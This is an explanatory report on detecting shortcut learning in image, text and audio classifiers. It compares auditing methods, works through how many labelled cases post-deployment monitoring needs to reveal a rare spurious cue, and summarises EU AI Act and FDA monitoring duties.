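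Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to two collections of film reviews labelled by sentiment. Many words, such as "wonderful", were valid predictors of the label because they express sentiment. Thirteen patterns had enough examples to test, and the rewriting test confirmed none of them as a shortcut. This was a small experiment with one model, but it suggests that the test can tell shortcuts from valid features better than statistics alone.

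The best evidence that UNMASK can name a cue without help comes from a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Classifiers trained on such data may treat the mention of a group, such as a religion, as a sign of toxicity. UNMASK was not given the collection's labels for eight such groups, but it found patterns that covered six of them, missing only "male" and "female". A simple list of the ten words that best predicted toxicity contained only insults. Using UNMASK's patterns to balance the data raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with hand-labelled groups.

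These biases were already well known, however, and the training data of GPT-4o, one of the language models in the study, may have included descriptions of them. A test on an unpublished collection with an unfamiliar cue would be more convincing. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that UNMASK cannot find a cue that no simple rule can express, such as writing style or topic.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* combines explanations with captions. The software silences short segments of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's answer, then keeps the most important tenth or so. Six audio models caption what remains, and a language model summarises the captions of 30 recordings into five concepts for each class. The auditor sees only concepts on which at least three of the six audio models agree.

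| Target sound and background sound | Fall in recall without the background | Concept reported for the background |
|---|---|---|
| Applause; laughter | 0.08 | Laughter |
| Car; male speech | 0.13 | Male speech |
| Liquid; female speech | 0.27 | Speaking |
| Bird; wind | 0.18 | Continuous sound |
| Dog; clock | None | None |

The method named three of the four learned shortcuts specifically. For the fourth, wind, it gave "continuous sound", which might still have led an auditor to the wind, and one of the six audio models did name wind on its own. There were no false alarms by the study's count, since the method did not name a background sound for any model that had not learned to use it. But an auditor who did not know the planted sounds would also have seen "beep" and "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for dogs. Some of these were mistakes by the audio models and others reflected real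 background sounds, so the auditor would have had to investigate them all.

### Comparing three models with OSCAR

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues tested on portraits, X-rays and brain scans, can detect a shortcut even if people cannot see the cue. For example, a network can often predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot. OSCAR measures how closely the audited model's ranking of important regions matches an attribute model's, beyond the match expected from a model trained on balanced data. For a whole test set, it uses each region's median rank.

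The method also maps where the agreement comes from. For each region r, it calculates

contribution = z_audited(r) · z_attribute(r)

where each z is how far the region's rank differs from the rank expected from the balanced model, in standard deviations. If the audited model ranks the jaw two standard deviations higher than expected and the attribute model ranks it 1.5 higher, the product is 3, and the jaw is a likely source of the shortcut. Comparing regions in this way requires images that are roughly aligned, as portraits and scans usually are.

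OSCAR needs labels for a known attribute to train the attribute model and to balance the data for the third model. A hospital could run the comparison for every attribute in its records, such as sex, age and type of scanner, without suspecting any of them. But it could not discover an attribute nobody had recorded, such as the copyright tags.

### What each method needs

| Method | Data it needs | Must the cue occur in those data? | Must the cue be visible? | Does it test reliance by intervention? |
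|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient probes (Vitry and colleagues) | Labelled held-out pictures, including errors | Yes | Only to name it | Yes, by removing concepts |
| ShortcutProbe (Zheng and colleagues) | Labelled held-out inputs, including errors | Yes | No, but it does not name the cue | Only indirectly, by retraining |
| Judging features (Fel and colleagues) | Labelled training X-rays, plus balanced ones for the repair | Yes | Yes | Yes, by penalising the flagged features together |
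| UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Labelled training texts | Yes | It must fit a rule that a program can check | Yes, by rewriting texts |
| Audio captions | Recordings of each class | Yes | It must be audible | Partly, by silencing segments |
| OSCAR (Achara and colleagues) | Images labelled with a known attribute | Yes | No | Not in the comparison itself |

Software can therefore name a cue that the auditor does not suspect, but these methods all need data that contain the cue. They would have helped the organisers of PASCAL VOC, whose pictures included the tags, and they could help a clinic with more pictures of moles than a dermatologist can inspect. They don't help the buyer whose photographs don't contain the cue.

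ShortcutProbe and OSCAR can handle an invisible cue, but neither can name a new one. ShortcutProbe returns an unnamed direction, and OSCAR must be given the attribute's name from the start. To name a new cue, a person or another model has to recognise it in a picture, text or recording.

### Borrowing data that contain the cue

The buyer could look for the missing cue in someone else's data. Public photo collections include many copyright tags, and the search for real pictures that resemble synthetic ones already uses such collections. The buyer could also run the classifier on a large outside collection, train a sparse autoencoder on the activations, and look for features that strongly affect the horse score but never activate on the clean photographs.

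In the toy network, the tag detector would stand out because it adds 3 to the score when active, compared with 2 for the horse detector, yet never activates on the buyer's photographs. EGEM would weaken this detector without identifying it. With outside data, the buyer could look at the pictures that activate the detector most strongly, recognise the tags and run a cue test.

The same idea could extend the gradient probes of Vitry and colleagues. When the toy network misses an untagged horse, the gradient with respect to the activations is (1, 3), which points towards the tag detector. The probe fails to name the tag only because its concepts come from clean patches. Outside pictures could supply the missing concept, though Vitry and colleagues did not test this.

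Chen and colleagues come closest to the proposed search. Their transcoder describes a network's computation as links between features, with weights that do not depend on the input. Using pictures from three public collections, they look for concepts that are strongly linked to a class but rarely active in pictures of it. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, this search pointed to graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. An earlier study had also identified both as cues.

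This does not yet show that the search would work for the buyer. Chen and colleagues tuned their transcoder on ImageNet, the collection from which the classifier had learned, so it had probably seen the cues with their usual labels. They give only these two classes as examples and did not run a cue test on either. Their formula also multiplies each link by how often its two features are active together:

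adjusted weight = weight × P(both features active)

If tags and horses appeared together in one of every 1,000 outside pictures, a link of 3 would shrink to 0.003. If they never appeared together, the link would be zero, and the search would miss the tag no matter how much the model relied on it.

Leaving out this adjustment would avoid the problem but make the links less reliable. When Chen and colleagues disabled the ten concepts with the highest adjusted weights for each class, a CLIP model's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Choosing the concepts by unadjusted weight lowered it only to 48%. DORA found detectors of Chinese characters using only synthetic pictures, which is some independent evidence that a search can succeed without pictures of the cue. But those detectors stood out as unusual, and a tag detector might not.

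The buyer's photographs would also fail to activate many valid features, such as those for horses in snow, so the list of candidates could be long. A language model could sort the candidates, as in the X-ray study. The autoencoder might have no feature for a tag that appears in very few of the outside pictures.

Researchers could try to settle this question with the classifiers from the experiment proposed for explanations of clean inputs, where a cue test would establish which models relied on the cue. They would build feature lists from outside collections in which the cue occurs at different rates, including zero, then rank the features that are inactive on clean audit data by their effect on the class score. The method would work if the cue regularly appeared near the top for models that relied on it and rarely for the others.

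The search through features would also have to beat a much simpler check, in which the buyer runs the classifier on the outside pictures and looks at everything it wrongly labels "horse". Any tagged cats in the collection would be among those errors. The search would be worth the extra work if it still found the tag when the only tags in the outside pictures were on objects the classifier labels correctly, or were too faint to change its answer.

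## Whether errors after deployment reveal the flaw in time

If the audit misses a cue and no software identifies it, the model's mistakes may still reveal it. Once the animal classifier encounters tagged cats, it will label them "horse", and somebody may notice. People who rely on monitoring accuracy in use consider this a reasonable safeguard, since a shortcut does harm only when it causes errors. Sceptics answer that the errors may be too few to stand out or may be noticed too late. Some are never discovered, because nobody learns the right answer. The label-free detectors described earlier avoid that last problem.

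### How many labelled cases it takes

Suppose that an X-ray classifier is right in 90% of cases. A cue then begins to appear in 1% of cases, and accuracy on those cases is only 50%. Overall accuracy falls by

0.01 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. If the hospital checks n cases, the measured accuracy also varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n) = 0.3/√n

A common rule is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. Here, the drop of 0.004 equals two standard errors when 0.6/√n = 0.004, which gives n = 22,500 cases. Even then, the rule would miss the drop about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured drop smaller as larger.

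The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the original accuracy exactly. If the 90% figure came from a test on 2,000 cases, its standard error is 0.67 points, which is more than the 0.4-point drop. The hospital could not then reliably show that accuracy had fallen, however many new cases it checked.

The cases that contain the cue give a much clearer signal. Among 25 of them, the hospital should expect 12 or 13 errors instead of two or three. An alarm set at seven errors would go off 99% of the time if accuracy on these cases were 50%, and about 1% of the time if it were still 90%. For a hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day, the difference looks like this:

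| What the hospital measures | Labelled cases needed | Days until it has them | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 22,500 | 225 | 90 |
| Accuracy on cases with the cue, labelling every case | 2,500 | 25 | 10 |
| Accuracy on cases with the cue, labelling only those | 25 | 25 | 10 |

The gain comes from knowing which cases to group. A hospital that doesn't know the cue could compare many groups, such as X-rays from each scanner, ward and referring doctor. With 1,000 groups of 25 cases each, an alarm at seven errors would produce about ten false alarms. Raising the threshold to ten errors would cut that to less than 0.1 on average, and the alarm would still detect a fall to 50% about 88% of the time. The hospital can therefore search many groups with a fairly small loss of detection. It is harder to ensure that one of the groups corresponds to the cue. A hospital that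 records scanners and wards but not printed tags cannot form the group it needs.

### Reading the errors one by one

Staff who examine individual errors may find a cue much sooner than they would by tracking overall accuracy. In the example, ten of 1,000 labelled X-rays contain the cue, and the classifier gets about five of those wrong, along with about 99 of the other 990. The cue therefore appears in about 5 of 104 errors, or 4.8%, compared with 1% of all cases. By the 3/p rule used earlier, a reviewer would need to examine about 62 errors for a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once, and about 600 labelled cases should contain that many.

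This is the best argument for relying on errors in use, but a reviewer who sees the cue must also suspect it among everything else in the picture. If the classifier labels a cat "horse", a tag in the picture is easy to suspect, especially if a heatmap highlights it. Traces of file compression, however, are invisible, and in the Dresden study of railway pictures most participants were indifferent even to a repeated background they could see.

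### Errors that nobody labels

Both calculations assume that the hospital labels cases regardless of the classifier's output. In practice, the output often determines whether anyone investigates further. If the classifier reports a tumour, a biopsy may show whether it was right. But a patient whose tissue is classified as healthy may go home, and the hospital may learn of a missed tumour only when symptoms appear.

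Whether errors come to light therefore depends on which way the cue pushes the answer. Follow-up tests will expose the false alarms when a cue makes healthy patients look ill, but when it makes ill patients look healthy, the errors produce no label. The pathology classifier missed a cancer in this way when it called a malignant patch normal because of the hospital the patch came from. The detector of AI-generated photographs had the same problem, and a marketplace that checked only flagged pictures would never find the generated ones the detector missed.

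Labels can also depend on the classifier. If a doctor sees the classifier's answer before making a diagnosis, and the hospital uses that diagnosis as the correct label, some of the classifier's errors will count as correct. In the Michigan study, biased models made clinicians' own diagnoses less accurate, so this is a realistic danger. A hospital can avoid both problems by sending a small random sample of cases to doctors who have not seen the classifier's answer. But if these doctors can label only five cases a day, collecting 600 labels takes four months, and collecting 22,500 takes more than 12 years.

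### How much of the error the cue causes

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* separates the error in use into two parts. Let h be the model's prediction and y the right answer, both numbers. Let h̄ be the model's average prediction for inputs that share the same valid features but may differ in the cue. Then

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

where E is the average over inputs in use. The first term on the right is the error of a predictor that averages over the cue. The second measures how much the cue moves the predictions.

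Expanding the square also produces a third term, 2E[(h − h̄)(h̄ − y)]. It is zero if the cue carries no information about the right answer among deployment inputs that share the same valid features. The formula is exact only if this condition holds exactly.

For example, take a set of X-rays on which the visible signs of disease are ambiguous. Half of them have a hospital tag. In training, 80% of patients with the tag were ill, compared with 20% of those without it, so the model predicts a probability of illness of 0.8 with the tag and 0.2 without it. The average prediction is 0.5. Now suppose that the hospital starts to put tags on X-rays at random, so that half the patients in each group are ill:

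| | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Predictor averaged over the tag | 0.25 |
| Variation caused by the tag, 0.3² | 0.09 |
| Model as deployed | 0.34 |

If the old link persisted, the condition would fail. The flawed model's error would be 0.16, lower than the 0.25 of the sound predictor that ignores the tag, so monitoring would give the hospital no reason to worry and would even make the flawed model look better. Its error would rise to 0.34 only after the link broke.

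The paper's own experiment shows the same reversal. Its models use numerical features of a mathematical problem to predict how likely one optimisation program is to beat another on it. Both programs use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the values unevenly while preserving their order leaves the right answer unchanged but alters 23 of the 59 features. A model that used all the features had an R² of 0.85 on the original test problems but 0.23 on the stretched ones (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). A model limited to the 36 unaffected features scored 0.45 on both. Anyone who compared the models on data like the training data would have chosen the one with the shortcut.

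The formula applies to squared error. Accuracy can behave differently, because a cue that moves a predicted probability from 0.6 to 0.9 adds to the variation without changing the predicted class. The second term contains no y, so an auditor who knows the cue can estimate this term from predictions alone, as in a cue test.

### What each kind of monitoring can detect

Besides the results, hospitals can monitor input drift, a distribution shift in the incoming data.

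| What the hospital monitors | Labels needed | What it can detect | How it can miss the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | None | A change in how often some measurable feature occurs | The cue moves to another class but stays equally common overall |
| Overall accuracy | A random sample of cases | A fall larger than chance variation | The cue is rare, or easier cases make up for the loss |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Enough cases in every subgroup | A fall within a recorded group | No recorded group corresponds to the cue |

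Suppose that half the animal pictures show horses and half show cats, and that a fifth of the horse pictures, or 10% of all pictures, have a tag. If tags later appear in 10% of the pictures of each animal, a detector that tracks how often tags occur would report no change, although the classifier would now mislabel one cat in ten. A detector that tracks combinations of features might flag the tagged cats, but it would also respond to many harmless changes, such as a new camera.

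An unrelated change in the mix of cases can keep overall accuracy level even while the flaw causes errors. Suppose the X-ray classifier is right in 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and two thirds of cases are easy, so its overall accuracy is 90%. If the share of easy cases rises by 2.7 percentage points, accuracy rises by 0.4 points, which would cancel the loss caused by the cue in the earlier example.

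Accuracy by subgroup comes closest to locating the problem, but it does not identify the cause either. X-rays with a new hospital's tag probably also come from different scanners and show different patients, and any of these differences could explain a fall in accuracy. The hospital would have to run a cue test to find out whether the tag is responsible.

### What a failure at a new site shows

Using a classifier at a new site provides a natural test because several practices differ there at once, and the link between cue and label may break. The resulting drop in performance can be large enough to see in a small sample, like the gap in the COVID-19 classifier's performance between its two sources of X-rays.

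The size of a drop in performance does not show how much of it a shortcut caused. The slides from new hospitals in Grisi and colleagues' tests, for example, were unfamiliar in other ways too. In a further experiment in the algorithm selection paper, models had to make predictions for a type of problem that was missing from their training data. All 36 combinations of features and training methods did worse than always predicting the average, with median R² values between −0.94 and −0.16, even when the features could not contain the stretching shortcut. Removing that shortcut was therefore not enough to make the models work on new types of problem.

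For medical models, a hospital often lacks the figures it would need to recognise a drop in accuracy. Independent external tests are scarce, as reported earlier, and Phuntsho and colleagues found that only 10 of 705 studies (1.4%) provided evidence on calibration or uncertainty. Calibration describes whether a model that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. Of the 322 formally published studies that compared ways of adapting a model, 97 (30.1%) tested at least one adapted version on external data. A hospital that buys a model without such a test has to establish what accuracy is normal on its own patients. If the cue is already present in those patients' data, the hospital will use the flawed performance as its baseline.

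### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires monitoring after sale for systems it classifies as high-risk. This duty falls mainly on the provider rather than the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that builds a diagnostic product on a third-party foundation model can therefore be responsible for monitoring that product without having seen the model's training data.

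Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout a system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Providers also need a written monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance on such plans by 2 September 2027.

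The dates changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | Main requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

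The start date of the monitoring duty in Article 72 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date of August 2026 did not change. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, accordingly lists the duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to systems under the first part of Annex I, which includes medical devices. However, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give only the later dates for obligations on high-risk systems.

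The difference may be small for now, because the monitoring has to evaluate compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The amending law also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the main requirements begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers can keep selling units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An unchanged classifier with a hidden strategy could therefore stay in private use without coming under these rules, although medical device law has its own monitoring rules.

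Article 72 does not require the provider to measure accuracy by subgroup, run cue tests or inspect explanations of errors. A provider could do all of these as part of its monitoring, and it is better placed to do so than a single hospital. If 50 hospitals each see one case with a rare cue every five days, one hospital needs 125 days to collect 25 such cases, while the provider could collect them from all 50 in two and a half days. But the provider still has to know which cases to group, and it depends on the hospitals for labels.

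The Act's rules on bias come closer to requiring a relevant check. Providers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting and correcting biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data for this purpose, within strict limits. This could help a hospital compare accuracy across ethnic groups, for example, but it would not help find a printed tag or a compression trace that no one had recorded.

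A separate reporting duty covers serious incidents, including malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health. Investigating a single such incident could reveal that the classifier relies on a cue that was not apparent from its accuracy figures. But this can happen only after a patient has been harmed and someone has linked the harm to the classifier.

### Expectations in the United States

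In a draft document, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that manufacturers of AI-equipped medical devices should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the agency's warning that performance in use "may change or degrade over time, presenting a risk to patients". According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the draft also recommends how and when manufacturers should describe this monitoring in their applications to market a device, and discusses ways to address bias throughout a device's life. The FDA still lists the document among those it plans to finalize.

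A related final document, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes these recommendations as nonbinding and explains that an approved device can change in line with its plan without a further application, provided that it remains safe and effective. Such a plan might shorten the time between discovering a shortcut and repairing it, but it does not help anyone discover the shortcut.

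Neither document therefore requires a manufacturer to run a check that would catch a hidden strategy. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a law firm's summary, reports that the FDA has also sought views on how such monitoring should work, including which performance measures and timeframes to use, where the data should come from, and what part human experts should play in reviewing results. For a rare cue, the flaw could come to light after 25 labelled cases or after 22,500, depending on the measure chosen.
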